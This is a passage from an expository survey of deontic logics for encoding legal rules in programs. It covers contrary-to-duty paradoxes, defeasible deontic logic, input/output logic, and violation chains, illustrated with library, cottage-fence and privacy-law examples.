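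An encoder risks creating this version by writing the duty in article 20 as "the provider corrects a system that violates the Act". That sentence entails that a system violates the Act, so SDL yields a duty that a system violate the Act. McNamara and Prakken describe a diagnosis, inspired by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, in which the "ought" applies only to the gentleness and the killing is part of the background. Similarly, an encoder can put the violation in the rule's condition and only the corrective action in the duty.

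### Ranking the worlds

Instead of only separating ideal worlds from the rest, as SDL does, Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 ranked them. In their semantics O(*q*/*p*), "*q* is obligatory given *p*", is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds in which *p* holds. Herrestad's library needs a ranking like this:

| Rank | Ada's loans | Notes in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Best | within the allowance | green only |
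| Second | over the allowance | red only |
| Worst | either | any other combination |

In the best worlds overall, Ada stays within the allowance, so she ought to. Given that she does, the librarian ought to insert a green note. Given that she doesn't, the best remaining worlds have only a red note, so the librarian ought to insert that. These obligations are all consistent with her having exceeded the allowance. The ranking also handles the gentle murderer paradox, if gentle killings rank below no killing and above other killings.

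The ranking works because an extra condition can cancel a duty. In McNamara and Prakken's example, I ought to let you use a salt shaker if you ask, but not if I also know it contains poison.

This approach gives up factual detachment. Nothing about what the librarian ought to do follows from "given that Ada is over the allowance, the librarian ought to insert a red note" and the fact that Ada is over it. The only unconditional duty is still to insert a green note. Adding factual detachment while keeping deontic detachment brings back the contradiction.

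A program could avoid this problem by deriving what is obligatory given all the known facts. It would then derive the duty to insert a red note. But it would also derive that Ada ought to be over the allowance, given that she is over it, because she is over it in all the best worlds that meet that condition. The program would have to include the breach among the facts when determining the remedy, and leave it out when determining whether Ada had done anything wrong.

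### Ideal and sub-ideal worlds

In 1985 Andrew Jones, later Sergot's collaborator, and Ingmar Pörn tried to keep factual detachment. Libal and Pascucci (2018), in *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions*, describe their system and a later repair. Besides the ideal worlds, it has "sub-ideal" worlds, in which someone breaks at least one norm. A second operator, O′*p*, means that *p* holds in all the sub-ideal worlds. Something ought to be the case if it holds in all the ideal worlds and fails in at least one sub-ideal world:

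Ought(*p*) = O*p* ∧ ¬O′*p*

This removes one oddity of SDL, since "Ada returns the book or does not" is never false and so is no longer obligatory. Jones and Pörn also required conditional norms to hold in both ideal and sub-ideal worlds. Every world counts as one or the other by its own standards, so the norms hold in the actual world too. Factual detachment therefore works, and the man who stays at home ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Deontic detachment yields only that in the ideal worlds he ought to tell them, so the two conclusions don't conflict.

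But the system still implies that he ought to go and that he ought not to tell them, so in every ideal world he goes without telling them. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named this the "pragmatic oddity" in 1996. The GDPR rules also produce it, since they imply that a fully compliant company processes all its data lawfully and erases the data because it processed them unlawfully.

Libal and Pascucci remove the oddity by treating the broken duty as merely ideal. Their example comes from the rules of Porto's public transport company. Ideally, passengers ought to have a ticket ready before boarding. If they don't, they ought to buy one immediately after boarding, and in that case they ought to pay the exact amount. For a passenger without a ticket, the logic yields actual duties to buy one and to pay the exact amount, but not an actual duty to have had the ticket ready.

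This matters little in the bus example, but it is a serious problem for contracts. Libal and Pascucci also encoded parts of the United Nations convention on international sales, under which a buyer may claim damages from a seller who fails to deliver. Their version treats the duty to deliver as ideal, so nothing in it implies that a late seller actually ought to deliver. Yet article 46 generally lets the buyer insist on performance.

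The encoding has 18 formulas, and an existing prover for modal logic answered each query in about a second. In one query, the contract requires the seller to arrange carriage, and the seller neither insures the goods nor gives the buyer the information needed to insure them. The program correctly derives from its formulas that the buyer has a remedy. But article 32 requires the seller to give that information only if the buyer asks for it. The formulas leave out this condition, so the program would give the same answer even if the buyer had never asked. A better deontic logic would not have prevented this mistake.

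### Time and decisions

Another repair lets duties change over time. Deontic detachment applies until it is settled that someone has broken or will break the main duty, and factual detachment applies afterwards. Many legal remedies fit this pattern. Until the due date, Ada ought to return *Emma* on time. If she misses that date, she ought to pay the fine.

The solution based on time does not fit Chisholm's own example, because the man would have to tell his neighbours before he set out. While he can still tell them, he can usually also change his mind, so it isn't settled that he will stay at home. Time doesn't help with the gentle murderer either, because the killing and the gentleness happen together. Prakken and Sergot gave an example that doesn't depend on the order of events. There ought to be no dog, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign. If there is a dog, there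 ought to be a warning sign, and in fact there is a dog.

In 1997, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logic that also counts a matter as settled if the person has firmly decided it. Their logic separates ideal obligations from actual ones. If a man has firmly decided to stay at home, he still has ideal obligations to go and to tell, but his actual obligation is not to tell. The logic therefore provides both answers the librarian might need.

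Carmo and Jones published further versions in 2002, 2013 and 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) examines the axioms behind these versions, which govern which propositions are obligatory in a "context", meaning a set of worlds that are still possible. In the strongest 1997 version, if two things are obligatory in a context, then doing both is obligatory, even when that is impossible. A later version applies this rule only when both are possible together, so it can describe a man who has promised to marry each of two women.

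The 1997 version is far too restrictive for law. Kjos-Hanssen proved that, with finitely many worlds, it allows only three kinds of model. Either there are no obligations, or the only obligations are things that happen anyway, or exactly one world is forbidden and the only duty is to avoid it. Ada's library example has more than one bad outcome, since she can return a book late and pay, or return it late and refuse to pay.

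The 2022 version has a different problem, which Kjos-Hanssen illustrates with exam grades. The same argument works for a library book. Suppose Ada can return *Emma* on time, a day late, a week late or a month late.

1. If the only possibilities are on time and a day late, she ought to return it on time. If the only possibilities are a week late and a month late, she ought to return it a week late.
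2. The axioms ignore any part of a duty that the context rules out. So in both of those contexts she ought to return it "on time or a week late".
3. What is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory when one combines them. So with all four possibilities open, she ought to return it on time or a week late.
4. What is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in a narrower one, as long as it is still possible. So once she has missed the due date, she still ought to return it on time or a week late.
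5. On time is no longer possible, so she ought to return it a week late.

Ada could still return the book after one day, but the logic requires her to wait a week. Kjos-Hanssen, who checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, calls this a limited form of "deontic explosion". Worse still, four axioms of the 1997 system imply that once someone has broken a duty, everything still possible becomes obligatory.

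Lawniczak encoded some of the AI Act's breach rules in Carmo and Jones's logic and reports that the provers handled them without difficulty. Kjos-Hanssen's results suggest that an encoder should check that the wrong duties do not follow, as well as that the right ones do. If a logic makes too much obligatory after a breach, a prover will confirm that the provider must correct the system, but may also prove that the provider must not correct it.

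In 2000, the legal theorist Jaap Hage doubted that a single logic could describe both what is ideal and what someone ought to do in the real world. He called the task "undoable", except for a logic such as Carmo and Jones's that separates the two kinds of reasoning. Later problems with their axioms show that this separation is not enough.

### Obligations in an ordinary logic program

Sergot's 1982 sketch of obligations in an ordinary logic program was much simpler. In his master's thesis, Herrestad tried to prove that a program built this way could not consistently represent a conflict between a main duty and a contrary-to-duty obligation. By 1996 he thought he might have been wrong, because negation as failure lets a program withdraw a conclusion when a new fact is added.

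Herrestad's notes can illustrate this. The clauses below are not Sergot's own, and X stands for a borrower:

```
1. ought(stay_within_allowance, X) if borrower(X) and not exceeded(X).
2. ought(insert_green_note, X)     if borrower(X) and not exceeded(X).
3. ought(insert_red_note, X)       if borrower(X) and exceeded(X).
4. ought_not(insert_green_note, X) if borrower(X) and exceeded(X).
```

While Ada has six books, the program concludes that the librarian ought to insert a green note. When a clerk records that Ada has exceeded the allowance, the program withdraws that conclusion and concludes that the librarian ought to insert a red note and no green one, so its conclusions are consistent at every point.

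The problem with line 1 is that Ada's duty to stay within the allowance disappears the moment she breaks it. This is why Herrestad complained that violated obligations "simply vanish" in such a program.

In this example the encoder can easily prevent it, by removing the second condition from line 1 and adding a rule for violations:

```
1. ought(stay_within_allowance, X)    if borrower(X).
5. violated(stay_within_allowance, X) if ought(stay_within_allowance, X)
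                                      and exceeded(X).
```

Ada's duty now survives, and the program can report that she broke it. The contradiction does not return, because the duty to insert a green note depends on whether she actually stays within the allowance, not on whether she ought to. Her duty had vanished because the encoder chose to include a condition that is not in the library's regulations.

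The clauses about the notes put the "if" outside the obligation, which in SDL makes one of the rules redundant. A logic program avoids this redundancy because it does not treat a rule as true just because its condition is false. When Ada exceeds the allowance, no rule is added to the Prolog program saying that borrowers within the allowance must get a blue note.

There is also a philosophical argument for keeping rules apart from true and false sentences. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (Haeusler and Rademaker, 2018) follows Hans Kelsen in holding that laws are not propositions. It treats each valid legal statement, such as that Maria is married to John, as an individual object that belongs to a legal system and cannot meaningfully be negated. The paper concludes that deontic logic is unsuitable for legal databases. A logic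 program gives much of the same benefit without relying on Kelsen's theory.

### Norms as constraints

A more recent proposal uses answer set programming, a relative of Prolog. The computer looks for "answer sets", which are collections of facts that fit all the rules of a program and can be thought of as the possible worlds it allows. The language has two kinds of negation. `-goes` means that the man definitely does not go, and `not goes` means only that the program cannot show that he goes.

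Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, represent norms as constraints, which reject answer sets but never add facts to them. Their version of Chisholm's puzzle, with the names slightly changed, has four lines, in which `:-` means "if":

```
1. -goes :- not goes, not -goes.
2. :- goes, not tells.
3. :- -goes, not -tells.
4. -goes.
```

Lines 2 and 3 have no conclusion, so they rule out any answer set that meets their conditions. Line 2 rules out the case in which he goes without telling, and line 3 the case in which he stays at home and the program does not establish that he doesn't tell. Line 1 expresses the duty to go. If the program can show neither that he goes nor that he doesn't, line 1 makes `-goes` true, but then its own condition no longer holds, so no answer set is possible. He must therefore go, unless another line establishes otherwise.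 Line 4 establishes that he does not go, which suspends the duty.

If the program otherwise leaves open whether he goes and whether he tells, only one answer set remains, in which he stays at home and tells nobody. Forrester's example causes no problem either. The program requires any killing to be gentle, but a constraint cannot add facts, so no duty to kill follows.

But Herrestad's complaint still applies. Without line 4 there are two answer sets. The man goes and tells in the first and does neither in the second, and nothing marks the second as containing a violation. Gupta and colleagues deliberately drop a violated obligation and compare this to what a human would do. A lawyer would keep the obligation, because the claim depends on its violation.

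Their longer example partly deals with this. A man has borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon. If he is ill and returns it at two o'clock, the program records the breach as `fail_to_return_by_noon`. But it allows this record only if he never returns the car or has an excuse that the programmer has listed. If he returns it at two in perfect health, the program has no answer set. This reveals a breach, but the program can derive nothing about what he owes his friend. The programmer could fix this by adding a rule that records breaches without an excuse.

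Permissions are more awkward to represent. Gupta and colleagues translate "*p* is permitted" as a constraint that rejects any answer set in which *p* is definitely false. If a library permits Ada to pay by cheque, the program would reject any answer set in which she definitely pays some other way. This supports an earlier warning by Boella and colleagues that constraints seem unable to represent permissions.

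### Encoders who need only factual detachment

Chisholm's contradiction requires both kinds of detachment. An encoder who wants a program to derive duties only from facts can therefore avoid the contradiction by leaving out deontic detachment. This is enough for many legal applications, because users usually ask what follows from something that has already happened.

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, built a logic with explicit conditional norms and a rule of factual detachment. A duty can apply only to a simple statement, such as "he goes", or to another norm, not to combinations with "and" or "or". In Chisholm's example, the logic yields a duty to go and a prohibition on telling, but no duty to tell.

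Two features of the logic answer earlier objections. First, the duty to go remains in force after the man breaks it, and the system counts the breach. It gives each violation a weight and looks for the decision with the lowest total. Whatever the weights, staying at home and telling the neighbours he is coming has a higher total than just staying at home, so a man who will not go still has a reason not to tell them he is coming. Second, the logic treats "kills gently" as a statement with no internal structure, so a duty to kill gently does not imply a duty to kill.

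The drawback is that useful inferences disappear too. A duty to pay a fine in cash no longer implies a duty to pay it, unless the encoder adds a rule for that inference. But reasoning about such norms reduces to ordinary propositional logic, for which efficient software exists. Deciding whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete, so it can be slow in the worst case but is no harder than for propositional logic in general.

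Factual detachment is not enough for advice given in advance. Suppose Ada must return *Emma* by Friday and, if she returns it, must use the front desk. On Wednesday she asks what she has to do. A program limited to factual detachment can derive the duty to return the book, but it can derive the duty to use the front desk only after she has returned it, when she may already have put it through the slot in the door. She could ask what else she must do if she returns the book, but she would have to know to ask that question.

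The program could itself suppose that Ada will do what she ought to until there is evidence that she hasn't. McNamara and Prakken report that Donald Nute, building on work by Loewer and Belzer, proposed a principle of this kind in 1997. Deontic detachment holds by default, and evidence of a violation cancels it. On Wednesday the program would tell Ada to use the front desk. If she then failed to return the book, it would withdraw that advice and tell her about the fine.

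## Exceptions and conflicts: attaching obligations to rules that can be overridden

Nute's principle lets a program draw a conclusion and withdraw it if contrary evidence appears. Many legal rules need similar treatment. For example, one section of a tax act may impose a duty, another may exempt charities from it, and a later amendment may change both. Lawyers have old maxims for when provisions conflict: the later law prevails over the earlier one, the special rule over the general one, and the higher authority over the lower.

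Some researchers think deontic logic has trouble with exceptions and conflicts because it treats norms as statements that are true or false. Standard deontic logic (SDL), for example, represents a norm as a formula such as O*p*. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) points out that philosophers commonly deny that norms can be true or false, yet most presentations of deontic logic apply "and", "or" and "not" to norms as if they could. On the alternative view, a legal norm is a rule, and obligations result from applying the rules to the facts. The rules still carry labels for obligation, permission and prohibition, but other rules can override them.

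### How an exception becomes a contradiction

Under one clause of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, a phone company must not close a customer's complaint, but may close it if the customer consents. Suppose Ben complains about his bill and later agrees that the company can close the complaint. Let *c* mean that the company closes it. A straightforward translation into SDL gives:

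1. If Ben has complained, then O¬*c*.
2. If Ben has complained and consents, then P*c*.
3. Ben has complained and consents.
4. O¬*c*, from lines 1 and 3.
5. P*c*, from lines 2 and 3, which means ¬O¬*c*.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, although the clause is perfectly ordinary.

Two duties can also conflict without any drafting mistake. Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, discuss an English case about a firm that planned to use two ships, the *Super Servant 1* and the *Super Servant 2*, for two contracts. After the *Super Servant 2* sank, the firm could perform only one contract and gave up the other. By Governatori and Mullins' account, the court held that the firm was in breach and had to pay damages, so it was still bound by both contracts.

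SDL cannot describe this conflict. If performing one contract entails using the *Super Servant 1* for it, and performing the other entails not doing so, the two duties imply both O*s* and O¬*s*, which axiom D rules out.

Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction between O*p* and O¬*p*, but the two together still imply every other obligation. For any *p* and *q*, the formula *p* → (¬*p* → *q*) is a theorem. By necessitation and axiom K, O*p* then implies O(¬*p* → *q*), which together with O¬*p* implies O*q*. The ship owner would therefore have a duty to do everything, including sinking the other ship.

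An encoder could avoid the contradiction about Ben by rewriting the prohibition to say that the company must not close the complaint if Ben has complained and does not consent. But the clause has three more exceptions, and each amendment would require rewriting the prohibition. This goes against isomorphism, the principle that each part of the program should match a part of the statute. In classical logic, the program would also have to prove that Ben did not consent. Prolog's negation as failure removes the need for that proof, but it leaves the exceptions inside the rule.

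### Hage's reasons

Jaap Hage made an early case for an alternative in *An alternative for deontic logic*, a paper given at a conference in Leiden in December 1990 (proceedings published as *Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, van Noortwijk, Schmidt and Winkels, 1991). He argued that the paradoxes came from treating rules as descriptions of the world and had little to do with "ought".

Hage imagines a small country where the law requires all burglars to be punished but has no rule about theft. Every thief there also happens to be a burglar. The statement "all thieves ought to be punished" is therefore true there, even though no such rule is in force. A logic that uses the same formula for the rule and the statement cannot distinguish them.

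Negation causes a related problem. If "stealing is forbidden" means that every act of stealing is forbidden, then its denial means that some act of stealing is not forbidden. Anyone who denies that stealing is forbidden would therefore have to accept that somebody steals. If the formula also covers possible acts, the denial still implies that stealing is possible.

For Hage, a rule is an instrument that turns facts into reasons. A contract, for example, is a reason why a debtor must pay 100 guilders. One cannot negate a rule, or reason backwards from the falsity of its conclusion to the falsity of its conditions. Other facts can change a reason's weight. The reason why a thief must return stolen goods becomes weightier if the theft left the victims in misery. Some facts exclude a reason altogether, as *force majeure* does with the debtor's contract. Hage insists that the absence of *force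 majeure* is a background condition, not part of the reason to pay. People normally mention it only when something has gone wrong.

This describes well how lawyers argue, but programmers could not yet use it. Hage left the formalisation for later and admitted that nobody had explained exactly what weighing reasons involves. Prolog clauses already have some of the properties he wanted, since a program uses them only in one direction and never denies them, but they lack a way for one rule to exclude another from outside.

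### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic resolves conflicts between rules by ranking the rules instead of giving them numerical weights. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, describe a theory in this logic as having three parts: facts, rules, and a "superiority relation" that records which rules prevail over which. A strict rule, written with →, always gives its conclusion when its conditions hold. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, does so unless a stronger contrary rule applies. For example, "a complaint about a bill is a complaint" is strict, whereas "the company must not close a complaint" is defeasible.

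Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use the clause about complaints to explain how to judge machine translations of the Code. With shorter names, and with the priorities written out, their correct version comes to this:

```
r1: complaint(X)                       => [O] -close(X)
r2: complaint(X), consumer_consents(X) => [P] close(X)
r3: complaint(X), complied_with_c(X)   => [P] close(X)
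r4: complaint(X), complied_with_d(X)   => [P] close(X)
r5: complaint(X), complied_with_e(X)   => [P] close(X)

r2 > r1,  r3 > r1,  r4 > r1,  r5 > r1
```

The minus sign means "not", and `[O]` and `[P]` mark obligations and permissions. `[O] -close(X)` is therefore a prohibition, which could also be written with `[F]`. Rules r3 to r5 let the company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other parts of the Code. The last line ranks each permission above the prohibition.

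To prove a conclusion, the program goes through three steps:

1. It looks for a rule with that conclusion whose conditions all hold.
2. It collects every rule for the opposite conclusion.
3. It deals with each opposing rule in one of two ways. It discards the rule if the rule's conditions do not hold, or defeats it with a superior rule that does apply.

Suppose the only fact given to the program is that Ben has complained. Rule r1 applies. Rules r2 to r5 oppose it, but nothing shows that Ben consented or that the company complied with the other parts, so the program discards all four and derives that the company must not close the complaint.

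If Ben consents, the conditions of r1 still hold, but so do those of r2. Because r1 is not superior to r2, the program can no longer prove that the company must keep the complaint open. It can prove instead that the company may close the complaint, because r2 applies and defeats r1, the only opposing rule.

If the encoder had forgotten to write `r2 > r1`, the program would prove neither the duty nor the explicit permission. SDL would instead produce a contradiction, from which every other conclusion follows. A missing answer is much easier to find and repair than a program that proves everything.

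A ranking of rules can contain mistakes, such as a circle in which two rules each prevail over the other. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) excludes such circles by defining a theory as consistent only if its superiority relation has no circles and its facts contain no contradictory pairs.

One of the faulty translations that Horner and colleagues discuss shows what an encoder gains by separating rules from their exceptions. In it, the prohibition applied only if the consumer had not consented and the company had not complied with any of the three other parts. They rejected it because a complaint alone is enough to trigger the prohibition. The extra conditions also cause a problem when information is missing, because in this logic the program has to establish `-consumer_consents(X)`. If nobody recorded whether Ben consented, the faulty rule would not apply,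 and the company would have no duty to keep the complaint open.

### Where the ranking comes from

The three maxims supply many of the priorities. In the complaint clause, r2 covers a special case of r1, so r2 prevails. To find which law is later, the encoder can compare dates. But the maxims sometimes give different results, for instance when Parliament passes a general rule that conflicts with an older special one. A lawyer then has to decide which rule prevails before the program can run, because the logic only records that decision.

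Even a complete ranking may leave doubts. Hansen, in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, considers priorities helpful but says that a formal method for resolving conflicts with them has been hard to provide, partly because of the "order puzzle". To see the kind of difficulty involved, imagine a caretaker with three orders, from the least to the most important:

- Turn on the heating.
- Keep the window shut.
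- If the heating is on, open the window.

If the caretaker looks only at the orders that apply at the start, he turns on the heating and keeps the window shut, which breaks the most important order. He could instead open the window after turning on the heating, or avoid the problem by leaving the heating off. He cannot tell from the ranking alone which of these the people who gave the orders would prefer.

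Governatori and Mullins ask what a program should conclude about permission when one rule requires an act, another forbids it, and neither prevails. The program could treat both the act and its omission as permitted, treat neither as permitted, or leave the question open. They defend the first answer because other rules may depend on whether the act is permitted, and a judge who has to apply those rules cannot refuse to decide.

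An experiment by Waldner and colleagues illustrates the practical effects of this choice. They gave a simulated robot arm a few rules for pushing a cube across a grid of nine squares. One rule forbids the centre square. Another requires the cube to be there if a sign turns red, and neither rule overrides the other. When the sign turns red, the program infers that being in the centre and not being there are both permitted. The programmers used this unresolved conflict as a signal by including a rule that requires the robot to stop when both permissions hold.

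They also tested whether the rules changed the robot's behaviour. A planner that removed every move it predicted would be illegal kept the cube out of forbidden squares in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the same planner without the rules. Allowing a margin for errors in locating the cube raised this to 88.7%.

### Permissions and implied duties

Because the program records how it reached each conclusion, it can also tell weak permission, the mere absence of a contrary duty, from strong permission, in which a rule that explicitly allows the act defeats the rule against it. Governatori and Mullins give an example with three imaginary sections of a tax law:

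- Section 1: anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a twelve-month period must pay tax there on their worldwide income.
- Section 2: citizens of a country with a tax treaty are exempt if they keep their fiscal residence in that country.
- Section 3: people who are exempt for any other reason, and choose not to pay, must declare where they do pay tax.

A visitor who stays for three months has only a weak permission not to pay, because section 1 never applied. A resident covered by the treaty has a strong permission not to pay, because section 2 overrides section 1. Section 3 requires the declaration from the visitor but not from the treaty resident, so a program that stored both people as "not obliged to pay" could not apply it.

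The same paper reconsiders the principle that whatever a duty entails is also a duty, the source of Ross's paradox and the gentle murderer paradox. Suppose a by-law forbids camping in the streets at any time. The philosopher Lou Goble thought a camper would have a poor defence if he pleaded that the law never mentioned Thursday night. John Broome replied that the camper has broken the law against camping at any time, and that no separate law about Thursdays is needed.

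Governatori and Mullins agree with Broome but add a second by-law, which permits camping on Tuesdays. In SDL the general ban entails a ban on Tuesday camping, which contradicts the permission. They suggest making the principle defeasible, so that if *X* is obligatory and *X* entails *Y*, then *Y* is normally obligatory too. The camper then has a duty not to camp on Thursday, but the explicit permission defeats the corresponding duty for Tuesday. This default rule would also restore useful inferences that Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic does not allow, such as inferring a duty to pay from a duty to pay in cash.

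### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took a different approach in 2000. In their input/output logic, a norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), which *Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic* (2022) reads as "given *a*, it is obligatory that *x*". The pair is not a formula, so it is neither true nor false. The logic takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. One of the papers in *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019), edited by Robaldo and van der Torre, calls such systems "norm-based" because they evaluate obligations against a set of norms instead of possible worlds.

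Two of the library's rules can serve as an example:

- (borrowed, return)
- (return, front desk)

The input is that Ada has borrowed *Emma*. In the simplest version, the program works out what follows logically from the input, finds the norms whose first part is among the results, and collects their second parts, along with whatever these entail. The output includes "return" but not "front desk", because the input does not entail that Ada has returned the book. A stronger version also uses outputs as inputs, so "return" triggers the other norm and the output includes "front desk".

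The two versions differ in whether they allow deontic detachment, and the encoder can turn it on or off without changing the norms. Other versions add reasoning by cases or copy the inputs into the output. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* counts eight combinations.

In the versions that do not copy inputs, "borrowed" is not in the output, so the program never concludes that Ada ought to have borrowed the book just because she did. A ranking of possible worlds produces such conclusions when one adds all the facts to the condition. Ross's paradox remains, however, because the last step adds everything the obligations entail, including "return the book or burn it".

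Broken duties can still make the output inconsistent. In Prakken and Sergot's example, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. The norms are (always, no fence) and (fence, white fence). If there is a fence, the output contains both "no fence" and "white fence", which contradict each other. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) reports the same result for Chisholm's sentences when outputs can serve as inputs.

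Makinson and van der Torre's 2001 remedy requires the output to be consistent with certain constraints. For broken duties, the constraint is usually the input itself. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026) explains that this is because nobody can undo what has happened, and people can only be obliged to do what is still possible. The program looks for the largest sets of norms whose output meets the constraints. In the cottage example, the norm against fences contradicts the fact that there is a fence, so the program sets that norm aside and keeps the one about white fences. If several sets are equally suitable, a cautious program accepts only the obligations that all of them produce.

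Constrained input/output logic has no known proof theory, meaning no set of rules for deriving its conclusions step by step. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* avoids the need for one by translating questions about what follows into propositional logic, for which fast solvers exist.

### A broken duty is not an exception

The remedy gives the cottage owner correct advice about the colour of the fence, but its output no longer includes the duty not to have a fence. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) acknowledges that the standard approach removes the original obligation. It adds that the situation could also be seen as an exception, which calls for different priorities, and that a mechanism for both views is still needed.

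Prakken and Sergot had already made this their main objection to treating broken duties as a kind of exception. In *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (Prakken and Sergot, 1996), they argue that methods for overriding rules are inadequate because they cannot distinguish a duty that does not apply from one that somebody has violated. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, name a 1994 paper by McCarty and work by Ryu and Lee among their targets. They restate the argument with three rules:

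1. A cottage is not allowed to have a fence.
2. If a cottage has a fence, the fence has to be white.
3. A cottage by the sea is allowed to have a fence.

An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong, because rule 3 is an exception to rule 1. An owner inland who puts up a white fence has obeyed rule 2 but still broken rule 1, and must pay any fine for breaking it. A program that lets rule 2 override rule 1, as rule 3 does, wrongly treats the inland owner as innocent too.

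The maxim that special rules prevail cannot distinguish the two cases, because rules 2 and 3 both cover fewer situations than rule 1 and both seem to conflict with it. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, Van der Torre (2013) proposes counting every unfulfilled duty as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides it, so that criminals have as few chances as possible to pass off their crimes as exceptions. This is a sensible presumption, but someone still has to determine that rule 2 is not an overriding obligation.

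People usually see the difference at once in familiar cases. A 1997 review of *Contrary-to-duty obligations* gives the example of a faculty meeting that everyone must attend. Serious illness removes the duty to attend, but the rule that anyone who stays away must inform the dean does not. A lecturer who skips the meeting to play golf has still violated the duty to attend, even after informing the dean.

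The objection is correct about systems that do not distinguish breaching a rule from overriding it. Herrestad made the same complaint about duties that "simply vanish". The objection shows that defeasible rules need a separate treatment of breach, not that they are useless for law.

Prakken and Sergot would keep a deontic logic with axiom D and embed it in a logic that handles conflicts between rules. The research summary *Deontic reasoning* also favours adding a deontic logic to an existing logic of exceptions over building a special logic of exceptions for deontic statements. One part of the program would then determine which rules apply, and another would work out what follows after a breach.

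### Chains of duties

Governatori and Rotolo put the separate treatment into the rules themselves. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduce the connective ⊗, where *B* ⊗ *C* means that *B* is obligatory and that *C* makes up for a failure to do *B*. A chain can have any number of steps. Here is one for the library:

```
borrowed(X, B) => [O] return_in_time(X, B) ⊗ pay_fine(X, B) ⊗ lose_card(X)
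```

Ada must return the book on time. If she doesn't, she must pay the fine, and if she doesn't pay, she must give up her library card. Classical logic loses this order because "*B*, or if not *B*, then *C*" means the same as "*B* or *C*", which would make paying just as good as returning the book. An ordered chain of obligations preserves the preference for returning it.

Governatori and Rotolo also give a rule for building chains from separate provisions. From "if *A*, then *B* is obligatory" and "if *A* and not *B*, then *C* is obligatory", the rule derives "if *A*, then *B* ⊗ *C*". This lets a program combine a duty in one section of a statute with the penalty in another. The method also exposes pointless norms. In the chain *B* ⊗ ¬*B*, failing to do *B* is the remedy for failing to do *B*, so nobody can breach the norm without also remedying the breach.

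They agree with Prakken and Sergot that a norm remains in force after someone violates it, and they find it odd to say that a violation cancels an obligation. They do call a contrary-to-duty obligation a special kind of exception, but they mean only that it offers a second-best way to comply. It never overrides the original duty. This answers the objection by accepting its central point, since chains deal with breaches and the superiority relation deals with exceptions. The cottage then needs two rules:

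```
r1: cottage(X)             => [O] -fence(X) ⊗ white_fence(X)
r2: cottage(X), by_sea(X)  => [P] fence(X)
r2 > r1
```

| Cottage | Duty to have no fence | Duty to have a white fence |
|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | in force and met | not in force |
| Inland, white fence | in force and broken | in force and met |
| Inland, green fence | in force and broken | in force and broken |
| By the sea, green fence | not in force | not in force |

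The program can derive a fine for both inland owners who have fences and none for the owner by the sea. It avoids the gentle murderer contradiction because it does not automatically derive a duty to have a fence from a duty to have a white fence. An encoder who adds the default principle from the camping example has to rank it below r1.

The last row depends on how one reads the sentence "if there is a fence, it must be a white fence" in the regulation. A chain activates the duty to have a white fence only if the owner has broken the duty to have none. If the sentence instead means that every fence must be white, including those by the sea, the encoder needs a separate rule for colour.

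A chain also implies that its later steps make up for the breach, but not every penalty does. Ada's £5 does not replace *Emma* on the shelf, and a prison sentence does not make up for a murder. Governatori and Rotolo remark that such a norm offers the person concerned two options, and that even the one that incurs a sanction can be acceptable. This comes close to treating the fine as a price. But the chain does record that Ada may not keep the book for another week merely because she is willing to pay.

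### When a program mistakes a remedied breach for a permission

If a breach followed by a remedy counts as acceptable, a program may wrongly infer that the breach was permitted. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, constructed an example to show how this can happen. It uses an imaginary Privacy Act with three sections:

- Section 1 forbids collecting personal information without a court order.
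- Under section 2, destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence.
- Section 3 forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction makes up for the breach of section 1, but collecting the medical information was still illegal because the company never had permission to collect personal information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them agreed without hesitation.

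Governatori then tried to represent the Act in linear temporal logic, which engineers use to check how hardware and software behave over time. The logic describes a sequence of states with operators such as "always" and "sometime". A prohibition becomes "this never happens". If permission is the absence of a prohibition, it becomes "this happens sometime". With a version of ⊗ for sequences of states, the Act has four formulas:

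1. If there is no court order, personal collection never happens, or else destruction makes up for it.
2. If there is a court order, personal collection happens sometime.
3. If personal collection never happens, medical collection never happens.
4. If personal collection happens sometime, medical collection happens sometime.

The company satisfies all four lines. Destruction satisfies line 1, lines 2 and 3 hold because their conditions are false, and line 4 holds because both kinds of collection took place. A program that checks compliance in this way would therefore approve the illegal collection of medical information, because it treats the company's collection of personal information as permission for that collection.

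Governatori claims only that the example refutes one natural formalisation, not that temporal logic could never represent the Act. One could list all the lawful sequences of events and write formulas to fit them, but a human would then already have done the legal reasoning. He says the problem can also arise in SDL. It can arise in any logic that counts a remedied breach as a legal state and treats something as permitted if it happens in at least one legal state.

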